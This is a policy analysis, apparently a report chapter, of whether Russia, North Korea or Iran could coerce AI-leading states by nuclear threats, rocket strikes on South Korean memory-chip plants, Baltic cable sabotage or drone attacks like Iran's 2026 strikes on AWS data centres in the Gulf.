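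The leaders did not mention AI in the declaration, but Putin told reporters that the three of them had discussed it and that it created both opportunities and threats. RT quoted him as saying that everyone had broadly agreed to pay attention to certain uses of AI to prevent threats to security. He did not specify the uses. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

In the comments Reuters reported, Trump described an understanding between the two countries that lead in AI and left Russia out. The omission may mean nothing, since he often speaks loosely and Putin was in the room for at least one discussion of the subject. But it fits what each country could offer, because Russia has no frontier AI industry to restrain.

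Putin explained the three-way format by saying that China, Russia and the United States are permanent members of the Security Council and that international security largely depends on them, according to a transcript in the nationalist newspaper Zavtra. Russia's economy is barely a tenth the size of China's, Reuters noted, and without its nuclear arsenal Russia would be an odd third member of such a meeting. The arsenal thus helped give Russia a voice in a conversation about AI without Russia needing to threaten anyone. It is much less clear that anyone will act on what Putin says there. A dialogue on nuclear risk would at least give Russia a place to raise the scenarios its doctrine comes closest to covering, such as AI-assisted attacks on nuclear command.

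### Crossed red lines in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best available test of whether Russia means its nuclear warnings. In *Reading Russia's Nuclear Threats*, Stulberg (2026) counts well over a hundred of them since February 2022 and describes a conspicuous gap between what Russia threatens and what it does. Ukraine and its supporters had repeatedly done things that Moscow warned them against, but Russia had not used a nuclear weapon by late 2026.

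According to Stulberg, the early threats surprised Western governments, which held back because they feared that Russia might use a tactical nuclear weapon to stop Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2022. That September Putin declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia and promised to defend them by all available means. In November Ukraine retook the city of Kherson, the capital of one of these regions, and Russia withdrew without using nuclear weapons. Many observers then decided that the threats were hollow and criticized Western governments for delaying military aid.

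Russia's warnings about long-range missiles followed a similar pattern. The Arms Control Association recounts that Russia said the nature of the war would change if the United States let Ukraine fire them into Russia. When Biden allowed it, Russia published its new doctrine and, two days later, fired an experimental missile without a nuclear warhead at Ukraine. The launch was a stronger signal than words, but it fell far short of what the warnings had suggested.

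Ukraine has also come close to meeting some of the doctrine's written conditions. In May 2024 its drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir that helps Russia detect incoming nuclear missiles. In June 2025 it smuggled drones into Russia by truck and destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia could have described either attack as interference with its ability to retaliate. Since then, Ukraine has sent large numbers of drones across the border many times, and these attacks are hard to distinguish from the massed air attack that Russia added to its conditions in 2024.

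The most recent case came just before the Shenzhen summit, when Ukraine crippled the bridge that links Crimea to Russia. The dangers Russia added to its doctrine in 2024 include an attempt to cut off Russian territory by blocking a vital transport route, and Russia considers Crimea its territory. Putin promised a "much more painful" response and, the same day, reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought.

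None of this proves that Russia was bluffing. Its doctrine allows nuclear use under certain conditions but does not require it, so Russia did not break a promise by holding back. It still had most of its bombers and nearly all its missiles after the attacks, and nothing Ukraine did put the state's survival at risk. NATO countries also never sent their armies to fight in Ukraine, and fear of nuclear war was surely one reason. The threats may therefore have deterred the most extreme step but not a long series of smaller ones.

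This is a bad precedent for a threat over AI. Ukraine's supporters sent more powerful weapons in stages and could see how Russia reacted to each stage before going further. AI companies also advance in small steps, so a government could watch for a Russian reaction in much the same way. It would probably find the risk of continuing even easier to accept, because a training run in Texas doesn't kill Russian soldiers or hit Russian cities as Ukrainian missiles do.

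The delay in military aid is the more encouraging part of the record for Moscow, because a few months' hesitation over a new AI model might help a state that is behind. But Western governments owned the tanks and missiles they hesitated to send, whereas private companies build the frontier models, in competition with each other and with China. A nervous American president would therefore have to order a pause openly and explain why.

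Stulberg warns that the danger has not passed. He thinks Russia's setbacks and Ukraine's increasingly bold strikes have made nuclear threats more credible and accidental escalation more likely. He worries most about attacks on bombers and other strategic forces. Each attack does limited damage, but together they might persuade Moscow that its position is deteriorating and that a preventive nuclear attack is worth the risk. He also expects Russia to feel less secure as its neighbours buy cheap, autonomous long-range missiles.

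That reasoning could apply to AI if a rival used it to gradually weaken Russia's nuclear forces. But Stulberg describes a preventive attack on an enemy that has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China both do, so Russia would need a much stronger reason to attack either of them than the war in Ukraine has given it so far.

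## North Korea's options against AI leaders and the chip makers in range

North Korea's 2022 nuclear law is looser than Russia's doctrine because it lets Kim Jong Un use nuclear weapons whenever he judges that an attack is coming. North Korea is also close to a part of the AI industry that would be hard to replace. South Korean companies supply more than four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory, a component of advanced AI chips, and most South Korean chip production is around Seoul, within range of the North's conventional rockets. North Korea could therefore threaten the AI supply chain without using nuclear weapons, but an attack on the South would probably start a war that Kim's government would not survive.

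### Warheads and missiles

Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that North Korea had assembled around 60 warheads by January 2026, ten more than a year earlier, and had enough fissile material for at least 90. Probably all but a few are simple fission bombs rather than more powerful thermonuclear weapons. A South Korean think-tank analyst puts the total at 130 to 150, according to Asia News Network's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*. The estimates differ partly because outsiders do not know how much uranium the country has enriched. The yearbook containing Kristensen and Korda's chapter puts its stock of highly enriched uranium at 330 to 1,860 kilograms at the start of 2025.

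North Korea has plenty of missiles for nearby targets, with more than 100 launchers for one medium-range type alone. For targets in the United States, it has four types of intercontinental missile and showed a fifth, the Hwasong-20, in 2025. Kristensen and Korda know of no public evidence that it has produced an operational nuclear warhead for any of these intercontinental missiles, and they doubt that any of its submarine-launched missiles are operational. An American president could not safely assume that the intercontinental missiles would fail, even though North Korea has never fully demonstrated that they work.

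### The 2022 nuclear law

North Korea's 2013 nuclear law provided for using nuclear weapons to deter or answer an attack by a nuclear state. It ruled out using them against a non-nuclear state unless that state joined in the attack, according to CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*. The law that replaced it in September 2022 lists five cases for nuclear use, some of which Kim could invoke before anyone had attacked. One is a "fatal military attack against important strategic objects" that North Korea judges to be coming, according to Davenport (2022) in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. Another case is the need to take the initiative in a war.

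In APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, the South Korean scholar Jun Bong-geun writes that the five cases cover almost every crisis imaginable. One is a catastrophic crisis that threatens the state or the safety of its people, which he thinks could include a purely domestic crisis.

The law gives Kim sole authority over nuclear use, but if an attack endangers his command of the nuclear forces, a strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan drawn up in advance. Davenport reads this as a warning against a decapitation strike, an attack designed to kill the leadership. American and South Korean forces have simulated such strikes in joint exercises. The danger probably seemed more real to Kim in 2026, after an Israeli strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, during a joint operation with the United States.

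North Korea revised its constitution soon afterwards. Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* repeated a newspaper report that the new text requires a nuclear strike if anyone assassinates Kim. But according to *Quick Take* (2026) from 38 North, a research group that specialises in the country, Article 89 allows but does not require Kim to delegate authority for a nuclear counterstrike to the Nuclear Forces Command. 38 North thinks the provision most likely publicises plans that have existed for years. The reference to delegation suggests that "automatically" means by officers with standing orders rather than by a computer, although nobody outside the country can be sure.

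None of the five cases mentions AI or any other technology, but a rival's AI could still make Kim more likely to invoke one. If he thought the AI had exposed his missile launchers, he might be quicker to conclude that a disarming attack was coming. He could also stretch the catastrophic-crisis case to cover an AI lead. But that case could cover almost anything, so a rival cannot use it to predict which advance in AI, if any, would lead North Korea to attack.

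### What North Korea has said and done about AI

North Korean leaders talk about AI mainly as something they want. The country set up an AI research institute in 2013, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea's AI Development Raises Sanctions Concerns, Report Says*. Its universities have since opened AI departments, and the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University aims to use GPT technology to replace intellectual labour, according to The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Ventures into AI*. The institute's director said in 2025 that it was sending students and researchers to Russia and other countries, but acknowledged that sanctions were a major barrier, according to The Moscow Times' *North Korea Seeks AI Collaboration With Russia* (2025).

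Kim has concentrated on weapons. In March 2025 he watched a test of AI-equipped suicide drones and said that unmanned equipment and AI "should be top-prioritized" in modernising the armed forces, according to Reuters' *North Korea leader Kim Jong Un touts AI suicide drones, early-warning aircraft*. That September he attended another drone test and ordered greater use of AI, according to Channels TV's *North Korea’s Kim Oversees Drone Test, Orders AI Development* (2025).

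The ruling Workers' Party confirmed these priorities in February 2026 at its Ninth Congress, which set national policy for the next five years. Kim announced plans for AI attack systems, drones, anti-satellite weapons and intercontinental missiles that can be launched from underwater, according to Malay Mail's *Kim plans more powerful ICBMs, AI attack systems and drones* (2026). NK Insider's *Party Congress reaffirms rejection of reunification, South Korea is now an “enemy”* reports that the party also wants to use AI and space technology to make the economy more self-reliant. RUSI, a British defence institute, notes that the congress listed AI among its "special strategic assets".

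Almost all of these statements come from North Korean state media, and they describe ambitions more than working systems. State media published only a summary of Kim's report to the congress, according to 38 North's *Expert Takes on North Korea’s Ninth Party Congress* (2026). In that summary, Kim did not object to American or Chinese progress in AI or threaten anyone over it.

### American data centres

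North Korea could hit a data centre in Virginia or Texas only with an intercontinental missile, so threatening to do so amounts to threatening nuclear war. It has too few of these missiles to destroy the whole American AI industry, so the threat is almost entirely one of punishment.

### South Korean memory

High-bandwidth memory consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside an AI processor, so that the processor can get data quickly. It is a specialised form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives these shares for the second quarter of each year:

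| Company | Country | High-bandwidth memory, 2025 | High-bandwidth memory, 2026 | All DRAM, 2025 | All DRAM, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SK hynix | South Korea | 64% | 50% | 39% | 25% |
| Samsung | South Korea | 15% | 33% | 33% | 38% |
| Micron | United States | 21% | 18% | 22% | 24% |
| CXMT | China | Not listed | Not listed | 4% | 10% |

These figures are for companies, not locations, but South Korea's chip industry is unusually concentrated geographically. The Bank of Korea calculated in 2023 that the Seoul metropolitan area accounted for 80.7% of South Korean companies' domestic production of all types of chips, and the Chungcheong region for another 15.8%, according to The Asia Business Daily. Samsung and SK hynix are also expanding in Yongin, about 50 kilometres south of Seoul.

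North Korea has tested rockets that could destroy chip plants within 70 kilometres of the border, according to Bloomberg's *Putin, Kim and the $4 Trillion Threat on Cold War's Last Frontier* (2024). In a January 2026 test, two of its newer 600mm rockets travelled 340 and 350 kilometres, a range that would put most of the peninsula within reach. Kim accepted 50 new launchers for these rockets shortly before the congress and said that they used AI to improve accuracy. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, February 25, 2026* (2026) could not confirm what the system can do, or whether North Korea can make rockets precise enough for its missions. The plants are clearly within range, but any estimate of the damage North Korea could do without nuclear weapons is an inference.

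Bloomberg modelled an all-out war in which South Korea's chip production fell by 80% and its total manufacturing by 40%. After a year, South Korea's economy would be 37.5% smaller than it would have been without the war, China's 5%, America's 2.3% and the world's 3.9%, or about $4 trillion. These losses also include the effects of disrupted shipping, new trade barriers and falling markets. Bloomberg's economists warn that the results depend heavily on their assumptions. They made the estimates in 2024, before memory chips became so valuable. The DRAM market grew by 385% in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

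No company, government or research institute seems to have published an estimate of how a stoppage would affect AI specifically. Bloomberg's assumption gives a rough figure. If South Korea's production of high-bandwidth memory also fell by 80%, and if Samsung and SK hynix make all of theirs there, the world would lose about two-thirds of its supply.

A loss on that scale would badly disrupt the production of new AI chips, but existing data centres would keep running. AI companies could go on training and selling models while they waited for more hardware. The United States would still have most of the world's AI computing power, and Micron, the largest remaining supplier of high-bandwidth memory, is American. AI would advance more slowly everywhere, and North Korea would be no closer to the leaders.

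### How quickly production could move

Replacing the plants would take years. SK hynix's chairman said in June 2026 that the company needed nine years to establish its main manufacturing cluster near Seoul (Kim, 2026, *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants*, Associated Press). He spoke at the announcement of a new chipmaking hub in the southwest, where Samsung and SK hynix will each build two plants, but the companies gave no completion dates.

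The government said it chose the southwest to spread investment beyond the Seoul area. Some politicians want to move the Yongin complex to Saemangeum, 250 kilometres southwest of Seoul, also citing balanced development, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix confirms $13 bil. packaging fab construction in Cheongju* (2026). Greater distance would protect the plants from shorter-range rockets, but the 600mm type could probably still reach them.

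Buyers can switch suppliers faster than companies can build factories. Samsung's share of high-bandwidth memory more than doubled in a year while SK hynix's fell. Such a switch would help little in a war, because both companies' plants are in range, and Micron's share also fell over the same period. Switching also takes time because chip designers have to approve each new generation of memory. Technical problems during certification forced SK hynix to delay mass production of the latest version, HBM4, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026). The Chinese company CXMT is growing quickly in ordinary DRAM but does not appear in Counterpoint's figures for high-bandwidth memory.

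### Would anyone believe the threat?

The United States had 28,500 troops in South Korea in 2024, and after North Korea passed its 2022 law the two allies promised an "overwhelming and decisive response" to any nuclear attack. That promise does not cover conventional rockets, but an attack on the centre of South Korea's economy would almost certainly bring in American forces. Bloomberg expects an all-out war to end with Kim's overthrow. American intelligence agencies wrote in 2026 that North Korea was "likely to remain deterred by U.S. and allied forces" (Davenport, 2026, *North Korea Seeks Nuclear Recognition for U.S. Talks*). These are judgements about what Kim would do, though they fit his behaviour so far.

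Under the credibility model, the case for an attack is weak. Suppose that destroying the memory plants had a 20% chance of stopping a rival's AI programme, which seems generous given how much computing power would survive. Suppose also that Kim's loss would be 100 from a war that ended his rule and 60 from domination by the rival, as in the earlier examples. Even if he were certain to be dominated otherwise, attacking would make sense only if the chance of such a war were below about 23%, and it would surely be higher.

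North Korea could try to frighten its rivals without attacking, by moving launchers and putting its forces on alert. But South Korea's "kill chain" policy is to strike first if a nuclear attack seems imminent. *North Korea unveils nuclear-capable rocket launchers* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that the 600mm launchers can carry nuclear warheads and that Kim has described them as fit for a "strategic mission". South Korean commanders could therefore mistake a conventional threat against factories for preparations for a nuclear strike. North Korean law also permits nuclear use when an attack seems imminent, so each side might attack because it expected the other to.

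Smaller clashes have not led to war. In 2010, North Korea shelled a disputed island and killed people, but the fighting stopped. A similar crisis today might alarm chip buyers, but investors seem used to the danger. South Korea's main share index more than doubled between June 2025 and February 2026, and Samsung and SK hynix plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on plants within North Korean range. The AI boom explains much of this optimism, but people would be unlikely to invest so much in the plants if they expected North Korea to attack them.

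China would have strong reasons to discourage an attack. In Bloomberg's scenario, it loses more than twice as large a share of its economy as the United States. China is also one of the two AI leaders, so a memory shortage could hurt its AI companies. North Korea depends heavily on Chinese imports, which gives Beijing some influence, and Xi Jinping visited Pyongyang in June 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee*. But Bloomberg expects China to side with North Korea if war broke out, so Pyongyang might hope for Chinese protection even if it attacked against Chinese advice.

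North Korea does not seem to have ever linked its military threats to AI or memory chips, but others have. In January 2024, after Kim spoke of being ready to "annihilate" the South if provoked, Tom's Hardware's *Memory chip production at risk as North Korea ramps up threats* warned of the consequences for chip supply. The remarks it reported did not mention chips, and Kim had also said that the North would not start a war unilaterally. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Korean Peninsula Update* describes the new rocket launchers as North Korea's main deterrent against targets in the South, but does not single out factories.

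Kim has asked the United States to recognize North Korea as a nuclear-armed state and end its "hostile policy". If he ever made a demand to help North Korea's AI efforts, the obvious one would be relief from the sanctions that block imports of computer hardware. This would be much more modest than demanding a halt to American research, and he could pursue it through ordinary bargaining over his nuclear weapons. North Korea could also get technology through cyber theft and its overseas IT workers, with less risk of war.

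The vulnerability of South Korea's memory plants may help Kim most by discouraging an attack on North Korea. A war would already endanger the roughly 26 million people in and around Seoul who live within range of the North's artillery. Because of the AI boom, it would now also hurt some of America's most valuable companies, and an American president considering a decapitation strike would have to take that into account. But these companies' dependence on the plants' chips also gives the United States a stronger reason to defend South Korea.

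## Damage to European cables and infrastructure as pressure below war

Russia seems to have found ways to hurt its opponents without starting a war, whereas a North Korean attack on South Korea's chip plants would probably start one. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, ships sailing from its ports have broken cables under the Baltic Sea, and people recruited online by Russian intelligence officers have set fires and planted explosives across Europe. European governments call this a campaign of sabotage. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, rejected the accusation in September 2026.

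CSIS's *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* groups sabotage with propaganda, hacking and economic pressure as ways to shift the balance of power without conventional warfare. A state behind in AI has reason to try such methods before making nuclear threats, and the European record gives some idea of what they might achieve.

### Anchors and cables

Ships were breaking cables in the Baltic long before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Passing vessels apparently severed the power cable to the Danish island of Bornholm in 2004, 2010 and 2013. A tanker's anchor caught it on 28 February 2022, four days after the invasion began. Russia is also not the only suspect in deliberate attacks. In September 2022, explosions damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines between Russia and Germany. ACLED (2025), a group that collects data on political violence, cites reports in the German magazine Der Spiegel that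 a Ukrainian commando was responsible.

Suspicion of Russia grew after two data cables failed on 17 and 18 November 2024. The BCS East-West Interlink connects Lithuania to the Swedish island of Gotland, and C-Lion1 connects Finland to Germany. Engineers restored C-Lion1 on 28 November and the Lithuanian cable at about the same time. Officials in several European countries suspected sabotage by the Chinese cargo ship Yi Peng 3, which had been near both cables. Investigators have not established who was responsible or whether the crew acted on purpose.

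On Christmas Day 2024 the oil tanker Eagle S dragged its anchor for about 90 kilometres and damaged five cables off Finland. EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026) recounts that after the first cable broke, the Finnish authorities asked the crew about the ship's anchors. The crew gave them false information, sailed on and damaged four more. One of the five was Estlink 2, a power link between Finland and Estonia. Its loss cut the capacity between the two countries from 1,016 to 358 megawatts, and repairs took until June. Another of the five, C-Lion1, was out of action until 6 January.

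Finland seized another ship on 31 December 2025. The Fitburg, sailing from St Petersburg to Israel, had dragged an anchor chain for about 130 kilometres and damaged two data cables between Finland and Estonia. In November 2026 the Helsinki District Court convicted two of the ship's crew of aggravated sabotage. It sentenced the Russian captain to three and a half years in prison and an Azerbaijani crew member to two years and ten months, and ordered them to pay about €1.9 million in damages, according to gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026). Both men deny wrongdoing, and the captain plans to appeal.

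Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026) gives the court's reasons. The anchor was up when the ship left St Petersburg, and its locking mechanism worked. The drag mark on the seabed led back to the edge of Russian waters, so the court concluded that the anchor had gone down before the ship left them. The chain then crossed nine cables and a gas pipeline. The crew kept sailing for about two hours after the Finnish authorities first contacted them. In the court's view, only chance limited the damage.

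This verdict is the best evidence so far against the view that the cable breaks were accidents. ACLED cites a Washington Post report from January 2025 in which officials blamed accidents, not Russian sabotage. Sweden concluded the same about the Vezhen, a cargo ship it seized that month over a broken cable to Latvia and soon released. Several of the breaks may still have been accidents. But a crew that drags an anchor for hours and ignores a coastguard's questions is either extraordinarily careless or acting deliberately.

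The verdict does not show that the Russian government was involved. Prosecutors did not allege that the captain had ordered anyone to lower the anchor, and nothing in Demokraatti's account suggests that the court traced the plan to the Russian government. This is the only case so far in which a court has found intent, and that finding is subject to appeal. No court is known to have found that the Russian state gave the order.

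### Counting sabotage

Sabotage on land is more common and often easier to trace to Russian intelligence. Charlie Edwards and Nate Seidenstein of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a British research institute, used public sources to build a database of confirmed and suspected sabotage operations. Their study, *The Scale of Russian Sabotage Operations Against Europe's Critical Infrastructure* (2025), describes a campaign meant to destabilise European governments and make it harder for them to support Ukraine. They found that the number of operations almost quadrupled between 2023 and 2024, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian sabotage operations in Europe almost quadrupled in 2024, IISS says* (2026).

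In another paper, published in November 2026, the institute found that sabotage rose 16% in the year to September 2026, although Russian intelligence activity as a whole declined, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). Arson attacks doubled from seven to 14, and incidents involving explosives rose from four to 11.

Other counts are much higher or lower because researchers disagree about what to include. *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) reports that the risk firm Dragonfly tallied more than 800 incidents "potentially linked" to Russia between the start of the war and August 2026. Stray military drones made up over a third of the 2026 incidents, and some may simply have gone off course. The Moscow Times (2026) reported in February that a Dutch think tank had linked Russia to 151 operations since 2022.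 ACLED maps incidents that caused physical damage or serious disruption, and also includes suspicious surveillance of sensitive sites. PISM's *White Paper on Russian acts of sabotage and subversion* covers only the countries around the Baltic.

Differences in what is counted can make a peak in incidents look like a lull. Small Wars Journal (2025) cites an analyst who found only four cases of Russian sabotage or attempted sabotage in the first half of 2025. Yet the IISS now describes November 2024 to March 2025 as one of three major waves, with 55 incidents. The counts probably differ because the IISS waves include hostile activity other than sabotage. Arrest figures are also unreliable. Dragonfly lists no arrests in Finland, although the Finnish police had detained crew members from both the Eagle S and the Fitburg.

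Still, the IISS and Dragonfly agree that sabotage increased in 2026, and *The Danger of Standing Still* (Burchell, 2026) describes the campaign as becoming "more frequent, physical, and overt". The choice of targets also suggests a purpose. In the year to September 2026, 57% of the incidents the IISS recorded were confirmed attacks on the arms industry, transport or energy. Poland and Germany, the main targets since 2022, are also important supply routes to Ukraine.

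Russia increasingly relies on people outside its intelligence services for this work. Dragonfly found that Russian officers carried out 64% of incidents before 2022 but fewer than 10% since 2024. European governments had expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover, so Moscow hired criminals and recruited strangers online. Some couriers do not know what their packages contain. These recruits are cheap and can reveal little about Russian intelligence if caught.

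### Patrols, seizures and courts

In January 2025 NATO began Baltic Sentry, an operation to protect undersea infrastructure. MarineLink's *Finnish Police Suspect Four People in Subsea Cable Breach* (2026) lists frigates, aircraft and naval drones among the forces NATO has sent to the region. They did not deter the Fitburg's crew, who broke two cables almost a year later. But surveillance probably limited the damage, since the crew raised the anchor only after the Finnish authorities noticed it and told them to.

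Finland caught the sailors but had trouble punishing them. The Eagle S damaged the cables in Finland's exclusive economic zone, an area beyond a country's territorial waters where foreign ships may sail freely. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the country whose flag a ship flies or a sailor's own country may prosecute that sailor after a collision or other "incident of navigation" there. In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court decided that dragging an anchor over cables was such an incident and dismissed the case against the ship's master and two other officers. Under that ruling, the right to prosecute would belong to the Cook Islands, where the ship was registered, or to Georgia and India, where the men came from.

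Henrik Ringbom, a Finnish professor of maritime law, said that ships from countries that did not care could now "continue to break cables without consequences". *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Helsinki Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the dismissal of the Eagle S case in August 2026. The court held that the alleged crimes took place in Finland because the damage affected Finnish power and telecommunications, and that the events were not a maritime accident. The District Court used similar reasoning to convict the Fitburg's crew ten weeks later.

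The rulings increase the risk for sailors on such ships but hardly affect a government that might have hired them. The appeal court revived the case against the three officers of the Eagle S 20 months after the cables broke, and by then they had left Finland. Finland let the Fitburg itself sail on after two weeks, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Finsk etterforskning er ferdig*. A state with plenty of old ships and poorly paid crews could accept losses like these indefinitely.

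Governments have gone further when the evidence pointed to Russian intelligence. After an attempted drone attack on a Ukrainian transport plane at Leipzig airport in August 2026, Germany publicly accused Russia and moved to close the Russian consulate in Bonn. In November, Estonia decided to close all its border crossings with Russia over a suspected plot against a drone manufacturer. These penalties are mild for attacks that could have killed people. The IISS thinks Europe has not yet made sabotage less attractive to the Kremlin.

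### What a cut cable would do to AI

Companies train a frontier model inside one data centre, or in a few connected by dedicated fibre. The chips exchange enormous amounts of data with each other but need very little from the public internet. A ship that cut every cable in the Baltic would not slow a training run in Texas. Cutting the cables under the Atlantic would mainly inconvenience engineers working on the run from Europe. A saboteur would have to damage the data centre, its power supply or the fibre between sites to interrupt the training. For the leading American companies, most of these are in the United States.

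Serving a finished model to users depends much more on networks, because a question typed in Helsinki may go to a data centre in another country. But if a cable is damaged, the data can usually take another route. Before C-Lion1 opened, data from Finland reached central Europe through Sweden and Denmark, and it can still go that way. Light covers 1,000 kilometres of fibre in about five milliseconds, so a detour of that length would add about ten milliseconds to the round trip, too little for someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer to notice. Sometimes even the damaged cable keeps working. In October 2023, something broke four of the six fibre pairs in a cable between Sweden and Estonia, but the other two kept carrying data.

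Text also takes up very little capacity. C-Lion1 is designed to carry 120 terabits per second, enough for five billion chatbot answers a second if each is about three kilobytes long. Images and video need far more, and a country that lost most of its cables at once would have to ration what remained. An AI company could then serve people from a data centre on their side of the break. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. The company would have to copy it to another continent only once, which would take about 13 minutes over an ordinary ten-gigabit business connection.

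A saboteur would therefore need to cut many cables at nearly the same time and keep cutting them. The Fitburg's anchor chain crossed nine cables and damaged two. Engineers repaired C-Lion1 in ten days after the first break, so a ship would have to return every week or two to keep it out of use, while the Finnish coastguard watched for it.

Better equipment could make this easier. Meduza's *Finnish court sentences Russian captain to 3.5 years* (2026) mentions Western officials' claims that the Russian military tried in 2026 to test new technology for disabling undersea cables, and a report that the CIA had warned Poland about the cables between Europe and the United States. Breaking most of those cables at once would seriously harm European banks, companies and governments, and AI services would be among the many other things affected. It would also be hard to pass off as an accident.

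Power links might be a better target, since data centres need a constant supply of electricity and Estlink 2 took months to repair. The 658 megawatts of capacity that Finland and Estonia lost is roughly what a very large AI data centre might use. But Estonia could get electricity elsewhere, and neither country trains the models that Russia would be worried about. An attack on European infrastructure would mostly harm European customers of American AI companies, and the US government probably wouldn't give up any of its lead to spare them the inconvenience.

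### Data centres as targets

There seems to be no confirmed case of Russian sabotage against a data centre in a NATO country. Russia and Ukraine have attacked each other's data centres in 2026, but as part of their war. The nearest equivalents are arson attacks on the ground stations that connect Starlink satellites to the internet. Someone set fire to one in Poland on 23 September 2026. Turkish police later made 85 arrests, according to DCD's *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack*, and Poland blamed Russian intelligence. In October a fire damaged a station in Bulgaria that the Ukrainian military partly relies on. Lithuanian police have linked Starlink arson attacks in three EU countries to the same group.

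Starlink was probably a target because Ukraine's army uses it, not because of any link to AI. But the same method could work against other digital infrastructure. The organizers apparently hired a foreign criminal gang, which needed fuel and a way through a fence more than technical skill. Data centres also keep transformers and cooling equipment outside, where an arsonist might reach them.

A single fire would matter much less at an AI company, though. Large data centres have guards and backup equipment, and the company could move some of its work to another site. A saboteur who struck the right building might still delay a training run, but Russia's networks of recruits are in Europe, close to the supply routes for Ukraine. Russia would have to build similar networks in Virginia and Texas, where the police would presumably start looking for them after the first few fires.

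### Staying hidden or making demands

A saboteur can protect itself from retaliation by hiding its role. A government that is only 70% sure who cut its cable will hesitate to strike back, and an alliance of 32 countries will hesitate longer. NATO has never defined how much sabotage would amount to an armed attack on a member, and Henry Wilkinson of Dragonfly told Cole that the threshold is probably unclear to Russia as well. This uncertainty lets a saboteur keep testing how much it can get away with.

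Coercion works only if the target knows who is threatening it and what they want. A government that denies cutting cables cannot promise to stop cutting them. Even if the United States agreed to pause an AI project, a ship might break another cable a week later, and Washington could not easily tell whether Russia had broken its word or a crew had cut the cable by accident.

Russia may prefer partial deniability, leaving just enough doubt to make retaliation difficult while letting governments guess that it was responsible. This suits its campaign over Ukraine fairly well because Moscow's aims are well known. When an arms factory that supplies Kyiv catches fire, its owners can infer the motive without being told. Wilkinson says that the campaign is "intended to deter European support for Ukraine".

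An unexplained fire at a data centre would be much more puzzling. Western officials would probably assume it was about Ukraine too, since Russia seems to have made no threats over AI research. Russia could tell Washington privately that it had started the fire and would start more unless a certain company stopped training AI models. It might have to name the next target in advance to be believed. The Americans would then know whom to punish, and they could publish the message.

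The campaign in Europe has failed so far, even though its demand is well understood. The IISS finds that sabotage has not significantly reduced military aid to Ukraine, and that European defence spending rose by about 12% in both 2024 and 2025. European governments might have sent even more aid without the attacks, but that would be a small result for four years of effort. Experts also disagree about the purpose of the attacks. According to PRIF Blog's *Not Yet War, but Peace Long Gone* (2026), some regard them as the start of a larger confrontation and others as the confrontation itself. The article disputes both views and predicts that the attacks will intensify.

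In the credibility model, such a threat can be believable and still achieve little. Suppose cutting cables had a 1% chance of stopping a rival's AI programme, which is a generous assumption. With the earlier figures for Russia's losses and a 60% chance of eventual domination, Russia would gain from trying as long as the chance of nuclear escalation was below about 0.6%, which seems possible for deniable sabotage. But the leader would have no reason to give in, because if it carried on it could expect to keep more than 39 of its 40 units of gain, against an expected loss of less than one unit from nuclear war.

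To frighten the leader, Russia would have to do more damage, and its methods would then become a liability because it cannot closely control a gang hired through intermediaries. Wilkinson sees increasing signs of lethal intent in the European attacks and thinks a death would be a significant escalation. A state that wants to raise the pressure gradually needs people who will do exactly what it asks and stop when told. Professional officers could do that, but if the police caught them, Moscow would have trouble denying its role.

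Deniability is less of a drawback for a state that only wants to delay its rival, because such a state never has to make a demand. To delay the United States, however, Russia would need to damage American training sites, which is much harder than damaging a cable in the Gulf of Finland with a dragged anchor. A state that wants concessions has to act openly, as Iran did when it threatened cables in the Persian Gulf, and risk retaliation.

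## Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. All three belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Iran claimed responsibility. The Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The strikes are the clearest case so far of a country that is weak in AI using force against the computing infrastructure of a country that leads in it. Iran had no nuclear weapon, so the case gives some idea of what conventional force can achieve alone.

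### Two days in March

Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf one day into the war. American and Israeli strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February, and Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at the UAE, Bahrain and other Gulf states, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*.

AWS divides each of its regions into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres, so that a failure in one zone leaves the others running. Its UAE region has three zones. AWS (2026) recorded in its public service log that "objects" struck a data centre in one zone at about 4:30 pm local time and started a fire. Firefighters shut off the power, including the backup generators. At first, Amazon's storage service continued normally, and customers who ran copies of their software in the other zones noticed little.

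The next morning a second zone lost power. The storage service can keep working without one zone but not without two, so many attempts to save or fetch data failed. Customers could not start new servers anywhere in the region. Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2026), reported that the outages affected banking and payments. AWS described structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

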